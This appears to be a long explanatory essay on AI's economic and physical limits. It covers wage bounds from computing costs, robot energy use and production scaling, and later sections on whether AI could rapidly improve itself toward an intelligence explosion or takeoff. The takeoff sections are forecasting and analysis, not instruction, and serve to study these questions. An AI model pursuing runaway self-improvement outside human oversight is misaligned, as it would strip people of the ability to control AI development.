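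If a shortage raises the rent on chips to $5, planners can earn up to $100 an hour. If new factories bring it down to 50 cents, the limit falls to $10, and planners who want $30 lose their jobs. Better software also lowers the limit. If planning took a thirteenth as much computing, the limit would fall from $40 to about $3 even if the rent stayed at $2. AI's inefficiency therefore protects a job only temporarily, and at the rates Emberson and Roodman measured, it might not do so for long. Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually stops falling, so the limit on wages stops falling too.

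Restrepo distinguishes essential work, which an economy needs more and more of as it grows, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. His examples of essential work include logistics, science and energy production, while hospitality, crafts and literature may be supplementary. AI eventually does at least some of every kind of essential work, because a fixed number of people can't supply an ever-growing amount. Some supplementary work may be done only by people, but only where they earn less than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, since otherwise someone would automate it.

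Labour's share of income then depends on how much computing there is. If every job took the same amount of computing, Restrepo's formula would reduce to

labour's share ≤ *H* / (*H* + *N*)

with *H* human workers and *N* digital workers. With 3.5 billion people at work and 700 million digital workers able to do any job, the share could still be as high as 83%. With 35 billion digital workers it could be at most 9%. People's total wages need not fall, though. Restrepo argues that a representative group of workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so employers outside must pay workers at least as much in total.

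How workers experience this depends on what holds AI back. If the algorithms exist but chips are scarce, AI takes over a person's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least computing. *α* plays the same part in an earlier model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which ranks tasks by the computing they require. If chips are plentiful and the algorithm comes last, a whole occupation can suddenly lose its scarcity value, and its wages drop to the cost of the computing.

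### Objections to the model

The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who commented on the paper in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain as reliably as Restrepo suggests. His argument about a zone without AI fails if production also needs scarce materials, land or energy, because the people in the zone would have to compete for them. For example, a company that makes $210,000 a year from a GB300 could pay several dollars per kilowatt-hour for electricity and still profit, but few households could afford that price. Restrepo accepts that scarcity would undermine his argument, but expects AI to increase the supply of these resources. Total wages can also rise while many workers lose, and Thompson and colleagues note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. If owning AI gave people enough political power, they might not pay workers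 what their labour was worth.

They also question the assumption that computing will keep growing. The yearly improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2018. If progress in AI chips and algorithms slowed in the same way, automation could stall while people were still cheaper. In support, they cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, such as inspecting goods, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the price of language-model performance has been falling as much in one year as it would in almost four years of halving, so the study is a poor guide to office work.

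Jobs differ in how much computing they need. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to physical work, which is easy for people but may take a machine an enormous amount of computation. If the amount is large enough, people could keep essential physical jobs, and a lasting share of income, for a long time. This conclusion depends only on computing, and the robots would be an additional cost.

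*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that the bottleneck will be the cost of having people check AI's work, which cheaper computing does not reduce. Suppose an agent succeeds on 15.8% of projects, as Fable 5 did in the freelance test, and a person paid $120 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each attempt. If an attempt costs $10, each success costs $253, of which $190 pays for checking. For work like this, an employer should care much more about reliability than about efficiency. Making the AI 100 times cheaper would lower the cost per success only to $191, while raising its success rate to 90%, with attempts still costing $10, would lower it to $44.

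### Which jobs AI could do more cheaply now

The table shows what an hour of an agent's time costs under different requirements, based on the assumed cost of a GB300 and its electricity. Actual prices are higher because they also cover research, buildings and profit.

| Kind of agent | GB300 chips per agent | Cost per hour | Electricity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1/57 | $0.02 | $0.004 |
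| Most capable models, high count | 1/5 | $0.26 | $0.04 |
| Most capable models, low count | 1 | $1.37 | $0.23 |
| An agent with its own set of weights | 3 | $4.11 | $0.69 |
| A brain-like program with 100 terabytes of its own | 347 | $476 | $80 |

AI is already efficient enough to cost less than people in rich countries for work it does reliably, such as translation, routine insurance claims and short programming tasks. This would remain true if each agent needed its own weights to learn on the job, since it would then cost $4.11 an hour, which is below the American minimum wage.

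AI must become more efficient before it is cheaper than people at some work. A person doing data entry for $1 an hour costs less than 2.7 million tokens a day from Opus 5.5, and agents are slow at clicking through menus. A sevenfold fall in price would close the cost gap, which would take about nine months at the rate Emberson and Roodman found. When a model can first complete a long engineering project, it may cost as much as an engineer, then become cheaper within a year or two. If some job required a brain-like program that stored all its own synapses, AI would have to become about ten times cheaper to compete with someone earning $50 an hour, and 66 times cheaper for someone on the minimum wage.

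For the many whole jobs that AI cannot yet do, the wage shows how much computing an employer could afford. An engineer's $120 an hour would pay for 87 GB300s and their electricity. Together they draw 200 kilowatts, so an AI that worked at the engineer's speed could use 10,000 times as much power as a brain before it cost more than the engineer. At the minimum wage, the limit is about 600 times a brain's power.

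## Physical work: the energy and number of robots needed

An AI system that drafts contracts needs power only for its chips and the equipment around them. One that lays bricks also has to move a body. Unless that body stands in one place and plugs into the wall, it has to carry its own energy, and it may have to carry its computer too. For a robot that works at a person's pace,

*w* = 8 hours × (power for moving + power for controlling) / 24 hours

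A robot that draws 500 watts uses 5 cents of electricity an hour, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Weight is a bigger problem than the electricity bill, because every battery and chip the robot carries increases the energy it needs to move.

### How much energy a labourer uses

A fit labourer can do about 75 watts of mechanical work throughout an eight-hour shift. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into mechanical work and the rest into heat, so they must use 300 watts to do this. The rest of the body needs about 100 watts more. Eight hours at 400 watts and sixteen at 100 come to 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day, or 4,100 kilocalories, about what a forestry worker eats. That averages 200 watts over 24 hours, of which the brain uses a tenth. Most manual jobs are lighter, and someone who stacks shelves might use 250 watts during the shift.

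### How much energy a humanoid robot uses

In *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of the G1, a Chinese humanoid robot about the height of a nine-year-old. It drew 135 watts standing still. They then put one arm through about 900 different movements, which changed the robot's power draw by between −5 and +27 watts. The change was negative when the arm moved to a position that was easier to hold. In their model, only 10% of the arm's power went into mechanical work, while 42% was lost as heat in the motor windings and 38% to friction that rises with speed. Muscle is more efficient, but this arm was lifting only its own weight, so a robot that carries boxes might waste a smaller share.

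Walking takes more power. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 31-kilogram humanoid that can walk or roll on wheels built into its feet, and reports its measured power in both modes.

| Movement | Speed | Power from the battery | Mechanical power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.4 m/s | 133 W | 38 W |
| Walking | 1.0 m/s | 173 W | 94 W |
| Rolling | 0.4 m/s | 94 W | 11 W |
| Rolling | 1.0 m/s | 111 W | 32 W |

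When the robot rolls slowly, it uses 94 watts, more than 80 of which go to things other than mechanical work, such as the computer, the motor electronics, and the current that holds its joints in position. Walking at one metre per second takes the robot 5.6 watts per kilogram, compared with about 3 for a person. At that rate, a robot weighing as much as an adult would need about 400 watts, as much as the labourer's whole body uses at work.

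Robots use more power for faster or heavier work. Tesla's Optimus has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts about two hours in active use, which implies that it uses more than 1,100 watts. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd estimates that the same robot uses 300 watts, so its power use depends heavily on the task.

Better software can save some of this energy. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a G1 to walk in a simulation where gravity at first pulled slightly forwards, as if the floor sloped downhill, and later pulled straight down. This training cut the real robot's mechanical work per metre by 16.3% when it also used recordings of human walking. Without the recordings, the saving was 4.5%, which is within the normal variation between trials. If the X2-N saved 16.3% of its mechanical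 work at one metre per second, its battery power would fall from 173 watts to about 158.

Most factory robots are arms bolted to the floor and powered from the grid. Universal Robots gives a typical power draw of 200 watts for its UR5e, a small arm, while large arms that handle car bodies can draw several kilowatts.

### Batteries and working hours

Batteries can make up about a third of an electric car's weight but usually only an eighth of a humanoid robot's, according to EEWorld, because a heavier robot is less agile and needs more energy to walk. At that share, a 70-kilogram humanoid would carry almost 9 kilograms of battery, storing around 2.2 kilowatt-hours, while one kilogram of body fat stores about 9 kilowatt-hours.

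TBPN Digest's *Humanoid robots are real but limited* (2025) reports that Digit, a humanoid that Agility Robotics supplies to factories, runs for 90 minutes to two hours when carrying loads and then needs 50 minutes to an hour to recharge. A factory therefore needs at least two robots to keep one task going without a break. One robot alternating between work and charging would still work 14 to 17 hours a day, about two human shifts.

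It would also go through about nine charging cycles a day. EEWorld warns that rapid, high-power movements can in some cases wear out a battery in 200 cycles, or about three weeks at that rate.

### Whether the robot has to carry its brain

Byrnes argued that an AI server could reasonably use 1,000 times as much power as a brain. In the same discussion, Cannell largely agreed but made an exception for robots. He thinks energy efficiency is extremely important in robotics, and that robots lag behind other AI partly because they lack it. The table shows a test of this claim for a robot that has a 2.2-kilowatt-hour battery and uses 400 watts to move.

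| Computer on board | Power | Time per charge |
|---|---|---|
| None (remote control) | 0 W | 5.5 hours |
| As efficient as a brain | 20 W | 5.2 hours |
| NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, made for robots | 130 W | 4.2 hours |
| One H100 | 700 W | 2 hours |
| 1,000 times a brain's power | 20,000 W | 6 minutes |

Cannell is right about robots that do all their computing on board, because a computer that would cost $2 an hour to power in a data centre would make such a robot useless. But the table also shows little reason to cut the computer's power all the way to 20 watts, because at that level the motors use nearly all the robot's energy.

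An onboard computer also serves only one robot, so it can't save energy by running many agents in batches, as a data centre does. Jetson Thor reads its memory at 273 gigabytes per second, so a model that fills 40 gigabytes could produce only about seven tokens per second. At 130 watts, that is 19 joules per token, about 20 times what Luo and colleagues measured for a model of similar size on a busy server. A smaller or more compressed model would be faster but probably less capable.

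The model can instead run in a data centre and send the robot instructions. The agent then draws 40 to 200 watts there, by the earlier estimates, and none from the robot's battery. But a signal over a mobile network often takes 30 to 100 milliseconds to get there and back, and the robot could start to fall in that time. The X2-N's walking controller updates its commands 50 times a second, and its joints adjust 1,000 times a second. The controllers that keep the robot upright therefore have to stay on board, but they are tiny compared with a language model.

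Decisions such as which box to pick up next can take longer. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. A remote model that writes 30 tokens per second would need about 330 milliseconds for a ten-token instruction, plus the network delay. That is fast enough for unloading a lorry but too slow for catching a falling glass.

Connections also fail, so a robot has to be able to stop safely by itself when it loses contact. A fault at one data centre could halt thousands of robots at once. A factory can avoid most of these problems by having its robots share a server in the building, which needs no battery. This would be harder at a mine or a remote farm, so robots there may have to carry more of their own computing hardware.

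Efficiency matters more in robots than in data centres, but mainly the efficiency of motors and batteries. Cannell expects robotics to lag until neuromorphic chips improve, but this prediction is weakened by the fact that a robot's computing can be done remotely. Human operators already steer some robots from a distance, so a 20-watt brain controls the robot without being on board. Those robots are still slower and clumsier than a person's own hands, so better chips alone would not give robots human speed and dexterity.

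### How many robots there are and how many it would take

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. The world average is 152 industrial robots per 10,000 factory employees, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal*. With 5 million robots, that average implies about 330 million factory employees, or 66 for each robot.

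Humanoid robots are far rarer. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They consider this trend unreliable because it starts from so few robots and because most buyers want them for research or marketing. The Straits Times reports in *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use that year, and that many of those were not doing productive work.

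Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (WAM, 2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, and *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (The Standard, 2026) gives more than 22,000. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites the head of a Chinese industry body, who put shipments from China alone at over 40,000.

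Around 3.5 billion people have jobs and about a billion of them are knowledge workers, so up to 2.5 billion do mostly physical work. In the table, each robot is assumed to replace one worker and use 10 kilowatt-hours a day, the figure in RethinkX's *How much electricity would a billion robots require*. That is enough to run a 500-watt robot for 20 hours, including remote computing. The last column is based on an assumed output of 10 million robots a year, several hundred times as many as in 2025.

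| Manual workers replaced | Robots | Average power | Share of world electricity | Years to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 million | 10 GW | 0.3% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 250 million | 104 GW | 3% | 25 |
| 50% | 1.25 billion | 520 GW | 15% | 125 |
| All | 2.5 billion | 1,040 GW | 29% | 250 |

These robots are slow. One that kept up a person's pace for 20 hours every day would work as many hours as 3.5 full-time workers, and every number in the last four columns would fall by that factor. Its *w* would be about 167 watts, slightly less than the labourer's 200. Robots' bodies would therefore already be about as energy-efficient as people's if they could do the same work.

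### Why manufacturing is the tighter limit

The world's solar panels generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025, 30% more than the year before. The increase alone would power about 175 million robots each using 10 kilowatt-hours a day, which is 11,000 times the number of humanoids manufacturers made that year.

According to Denain and Rivière, if demand for humanoid robots soared, the first parts to run out would be reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. A humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, one type of these gears, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. Even if robot makers got them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands as complex as those Tesla is developing could triple the number of reducers per robot. Cameras, bearings and batteries would be less of a constraint, because other industries already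 buy them in enormous numbers.

Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West, although a company can convert an existing American car plant in six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

To see how fast humanoid robot production could grow in an emergency, Denain and Rivière studied earlier surges in demand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold per year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold per year afterwards. If robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to do most manual work, they think the industry could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million only if things went unusually well. These estimates assume ordinary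 human engineers and managers.

Todd is more optimistic. The car industry makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If it could turn half that mass into 80-kilogram robots, it would make nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that a superintelligence could reach that rate in about one year. But a billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Todd acknowledges that some part like this could be the bottleneck.

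Robots that work well can also spread slowly for practical reasons. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* recalls a robotics company whose product worked fine six years earlier and needed no major breakthrough, yet still isn't everywhere. The likely causes are repairs, reliability and thin profit margins.

The spread of AI in physical work may not depend on humanoids, though. The IFR expects no mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term, but it expects AI to become widespread in conventional industrial robots over the next five to ten years.

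### AI that directs human workers

AI can direct people doing physical work before robots are able to do it. A worker wears a camera and an earpiece, and an AI system watches the job and explains the next step, so that someone with little training can wire a house or service a turbine. *The industrial explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes this as the first phase of a process in which AI could speed up industrial growth.

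Forethought estimates the gain from AI direction using differences between people. In two studies, workers three standard deviations above the average, about the best in a thousand, did 1.6 and 1.9 times as much as an average worker. Forethought therefore assumes that AI direction could roughly double what each worker does, and that better-run firms could triple output again. It regards the combined sixfold gain as aggressive for building robots, because new factories would still take time. One critic, David Manheim, thinks the estimate could be far too low, since in real data the best workers are sometimes many times better than the rest. On the other hand, instructions through an earpiece can't give a beginner the manual skill of an experienced plasterer.

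If AI direction made 100 million manual workers 60% more productive, the extra output would equal the work of 60 million people. Supplying that work with robots, at one robot per worker, would take six years of production at 10 million robots a year. The AI agents would draw 4 to 20 gigawatts while all 100 million people were working. Averaged over 24 hours, *w* would be 22 to 111 watts for each additional worker's output. This is less than for a robot, because the workers eat whether or not an AI directs them.

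Directed workers could also build the robot factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the 20 plants would take about 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. These numbers are small enough that a shortage of robots need not delay robot production. But people need sleep, can quit, and may demand higher wages once AI has made their physical labour more valuable.

### How fast robots could build more robots

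Once robots can do every job in the supply chain, from mining to final assembly, their number could grow exponentially. *The industrial explosion* uses two methods to estimate that the first doubling would take about a year or less. One method compares the value of what factories produce in a year with the cost of their buildings and equipment, then adjusts for better management by AI.

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year at the same wage. If the robot costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

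The five-month estimate of the doubling time is too simple, as Forethought explains. Today's price includes only a small yearly share of the cost of a factory that lasts about ten years. If the robots had to build new factories for each doubling, and doubled every two years, that part of the price would rise fivefold. Doubling in five months would also require finishing factories in weeks. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years. Free AI labour for design and management might then halve the cost and shorten the doubling time to about one year.

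The calculation also assumes that robots never stop to charge. If they worked 16 hours a day, as Digit might, they would earn $160,000, and the five months would become seven and a half.

A more serious objection is that the report implicitly assumes all output goes into more robots and factories, as Tom Davidson, who worked on it, concedes in the comments. Today the world reinvests about 20% of its output and consumes the rest. At that rate each doubling would take five times as long, so 10 million robots would take about 40 years to become 2.5 billion, rather than eight.

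Another reader argued that energy limits how fast a factory can copy itself. A solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make it, and a wind turbine takes about half a year, so a factory powered only by its own solar panels would need at least one to four years to copy itself. Others replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double in days, so the limit comes from present panels and not from physics. The limit also would not apply at the start, because the early robots could use the existing grid. Ten million robots would draw about 4 of the grid's 3,500 gigawatts.

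Forethought expects later doublings to be much faster, because production costs fall as industries produce more. It calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 robots at 100 watts each, a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025. If every thousandfold increase in production made doubling ten times faster, the doubling time would eventually fall from a year to a few hours. With a less favourable assumption, it would fall only to a few days. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Robin Hanson estimates that the economy would come to double about every month if the next jump in growth resembled earlier ones, such as the arrival of farming and industry.

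Some readers thought even Forethought's timeline was too slow for a superintelligence. The estimate for the first doubling is easier to believe than the later ones. Denain and Rivière found that, in an emergency, human-run industries could double their output of established kinds of robot in 10 to 16 months. The later estimates extrapolate a trend across nine orders of magnitude, and on Forethought's most aggressive assumption the same method gives a doubling time of under a second, which no factory could achieve. Forethought also notes that one kind of machine improving more slowly than the others could slow overall growth.

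Energy efficiency would start to limit the number of robots only near the end of this growth. If each robot used 500 watts instead of 100, the same sunlight would support a fifth as many robots, which is still 8,000 for each person who does physical work today.

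## Whether efficiency limits would slow AI's self-improvement

An AI system could improve itself by writing better software for the chips it already runs on, whereas robots need factories before they can build more robots. The pace of that self-improvement largely determines the speed of a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cannell thinks people can partly predict this pace from the brain's efficiency.

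### The argument from the brain's efficiency

Suppose the brain uses a million times as much energy as the practical physical minimum. Computers that matched the brain's efficiency could then still become a million times more efficient. That is about 20 doublings, which would take two decades at one doubling a year. Human-level AI systems could do the research themselves and perhaps make those gains much faster, which would make the takeoff fast.

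If the brain is already close to the limits, engineers would have to make most of the possible improvements just to match it. The resulting AI would find little left to improve, so takeoff would be slower. Cannell believes this is the case, because he puts the brain within a factor of ten, or little more than three doublings, of the best conventional computer of its size.

The argument assumes that computers reach human ability and the brain's energy efficiency at about the same time. Readers of Cannell's 2022 essay objected that companies would run a human-level AI on hardware much less efficient than the brain. One reader compared brains with birds, which fly further per calorie than aeroplanes do. Airlines use aeroplanes anyway, because fuel is cheap and passengers want speed.

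Cannell's own numbers support the objection. He estimates that a brain-sized agent running on graphics chips would use 1 kilowatt, a hundred times what he thinks the brain uses. If AI reached human level on such chips, hardware could still become a hundred times more efficient, even if the brain were at the limit.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks evolution left large inefficiencies in both the brain's hardware and its algorithms. In a 2021 essay on forecasting AI, he compared the brain with the enzyme ATP synthase, which wastes almost no energy after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution. Neurons are much younger, and he thinks they waste nearly all their energy pumping ions. The mental abilities that set people apart are younger still, so he expects the brain's algorithms to be less than 1% as efficient as the best possible ones.

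On this view, an AI slightly better than people at AI research would find large improvements quickly and use them to find more. It could become vastly more capable without using an unrealistic amount of energy. Yudkowsky also expects it to develop nanotechnology: molecular machines that could build far better computers than today's factories can.

Differences between brains offer some support for his claim about algorithms. One of Cannell's readers pointed out that John von Neumann's brain used about as much energy as anyone else's. Cannell replied that von Neumann had learned unusually efficient ways to calculate, but was not orders of magnitude more productive than other people. Another reader asked whether Cannell's argument would also put animal brains near the physical limit. It probably would, since a chimpanzee's neurons work much like a person's. A chimpanzee's brain is a third of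 the size of a person's, but that difference alone seems too small to explain why chimpanzees can't do algebra. What a brain computes must matter too, and we can learn little about that from the energy each operation uses.

### Where they really disagree

In a 2023 discussion, Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky's fast takeoff would need some combination of vastly better software, vastly better chips from existing factories, and a new manufacturing technology such as nanotechnology. If Cannell is right about the physics, better chips and new manufacturing would bring much smaller gains than Yudkowsky expects. Physics does not limit software in the same way, because a better algorithm does the same job with fewer operations.

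Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that a superintelligence could also use a brain the size of a factory. One large power station could power 50 million human brains, so a machine far less efficient than a brain could still be far more capable than a person. Cannell eventually agreed that, leaving nanotechnology aside, the main question is how much software can still improve.

Estimates of this room differ widely, as Cannell's disagreement with Byrnes about the gaming computer shows. Cannell thinks that running a brain-like AI on graphics cards takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, while Byrnes thinks 8 × 10^13 would probably be enough. This 1,250-fold difference, about ten doublings, is larger than the two-hundredfold gain, fewer than eight doublings, that Ho and colleagues think conventional chips could still make over those of 2023.

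### When software improvement would feed on itself

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and AI agents do all its research. If the agents find a way to halve the computation each of them needs, *w*, the power behind each digital worker, also halves, and the company can run twice as many researchers. But the easiest improvements come first, so the next one takes more research. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the amount of research each improvement takes.

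Economists summarise this in one number, the returns to research, or *r*. When the total research done so far doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it is below 1, each takes longer:

time for one doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

This simple version assumes that AI does all the research and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. The table also assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

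| *r* | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long as the last | 1,000 years | 1,800 years |
| 1 | the same time | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 4% less time | 4 months | 4 years |
| 2.52 | 34% less time | 4 days | 17 months |

All rows except the second use estimates from Tadepalli (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a best estimate of 1.07 for the returns to efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Even if the best estimate is right and progress accelerates without new chips, a thousandfold gain could still take years.

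Tadepalli argues that efficiency is not enough, because some research needs abilities that no number of weaker researchers can replace. As he puts it, standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore also tracks capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and there are unlimited copies of it, research effort can grow at most by a factor of

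(1 / (1 − *α*))^(1 / (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With his value of 0.61, AI that could do half the tasks would raise research effort at most 6-fold, while AI that could do 90% would raise it up to 370-fold. But if AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company would only spread the same computing over more kinds of work.

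Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, well above the necessary threshold of 1, although his interval extends down to 0.60. He ran the model many times with values drawn from his ranges. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs, and efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

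### How fast software has been improving

Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, more than estimates of any other input. The 13-fold yearly fall in prices is a poor measure of this progress because it also reflects better chips and lower profit margins.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives two reasons why past progress may not continue on a fixed set of chips. Much of it may have come from better training data instead of better algorithms. A few algorithmic changes that help more as companies train larger models may also account for much of the measured gain. A company with no new chips could not keep increasing the size of its training runs, so it would miss out on these gains.

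### Whether experiments need too many chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips as other AI work. Even if a million very capable agents thought of a million improvements in an hour, they might have to wait months to find out which ones work.

Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula that economists apply to factories:

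speed of progress = (½ *K*^*ρ* + ½ *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*K* is the computing available for research and *L* is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. *ρ* measures how well thinking can stand in for computing. If *ρ* is negative, extra thinking cannot raise the speed above 2^(−1/*ρ*).

| *ρ* | Where the value comes from | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Near the low end of economists' estimates | 2 times today's |
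| −0.4 | American manufacturing | 6 times |
| −0.2 | Low end of Davidson's likely range | 32 times |
| −0.15 | High end of economists' estimates | 100 times |
| 0 | High end of Davidson's likely range | no maximum |

Researchers at Epoch AI used the manufacturing value to argue that a software explosion would stop before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson thinks this value is too low for AI research. Economists measured it in industries where the ratio of workers to machines varied by only about a factor of two, whereas the amount of thinking in AI research could grow many thousandfold. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only sixfold, since they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones.

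Davidson's most important reply is that experiments also need less computation as algorithms improve. If an algorithm needs half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests of it. A sceptic could answer that only tests close in size to the largest models count, and better algorithms don't allow many more of those. Davidson points out that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips over the previous decade, so companies could run fewer and fewer tests of that size. He argues that progress should have slowed if such tests were essential, but it did not.

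Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing. In one model, which counted experiments of any size, it could do so quite easily, but in the other, which measured experiments relative to the size of the largest AI models, it hardly could. The result therefore depends on whether experiments' size relative to the largest AI models matters, which Davidson and the sceptics dispute.

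*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its sceptical calculation on giving computing about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. If better software adds AI researchers but no computing, doubling the researchers counts as only a third of a doubling in research, and the returns fall about threefold, to below 1. The same cut would reduce Tadepalli's best estimate from 1.07 to 0.36, and the top of his range from 2.52 to 0.84. He left the computing needed for experiments out of his model, so his 49% is probably too high if the sceptics are right. If Davidson is right that better software also allows many more experiments, most of the cut disappears.

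The post proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. Until someone does this, estimates will depend partly on judgement. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that, within a year and without new hardware, software progress will improve AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation would.

### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

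The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the main measure of Anthropic's models, a score combining many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times.

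METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. This weakens any argument that AI must approach the brain's efficiency before it can speed up its own development, because the models that helped Anthropic's researchers ran on ordinary AI chips.

But some of the credit may belong to the chips used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

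speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

To double the speed without more computing, AI would have to make the researchers 3.5 times as productive. If the company also doubled its research computing, doubling their productivity would be enough. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing to test them. Tadepalli calculates that this extra computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

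Employees with access to the most capable internal model reported, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Greenblatt's model, this should have made software progress almost four times as fast with the same research computing. Either the employees overestimated the benefit, or something other than labour held progress back.

A doubling in the speed of AI progress also does not yet amount to an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and may not have extended to tasks whose answers are hard to check. A new kind of model can thus speed up progress without starting a self-sustaining loop. At Anthropic, AI still mostly assisted people instead of doing research alone, though METR saw signs that this could change soon.

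METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but was not confident about this, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

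### What more copies add

As *w* falls, a company can run more AI researchers on the same power. Whether that speeds up research depends on how well they can divide the work. Suppose a project needs six days of programming and then a 30-day experiment. A thousand agents might finish the programming in minutes, but the experiment would still take 30 days, so the whole project would take about 30 days instead of 36.

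Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave out a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. In those models, any number of researchers can contribute at once, even if each adds less than the one before. Trammell adds a ceiling because some steps have to wait for the results of others, and the agents have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine what they find. The agents can't get around this limit by trying every possibility at once. A model with 10 trillion one-bit weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

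Better coordination tools can raise the limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, it never matters. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole improves, runaway growth still happens, only later. If it rises even more slowly, automating research may lead to a faster but steady rate of growth.

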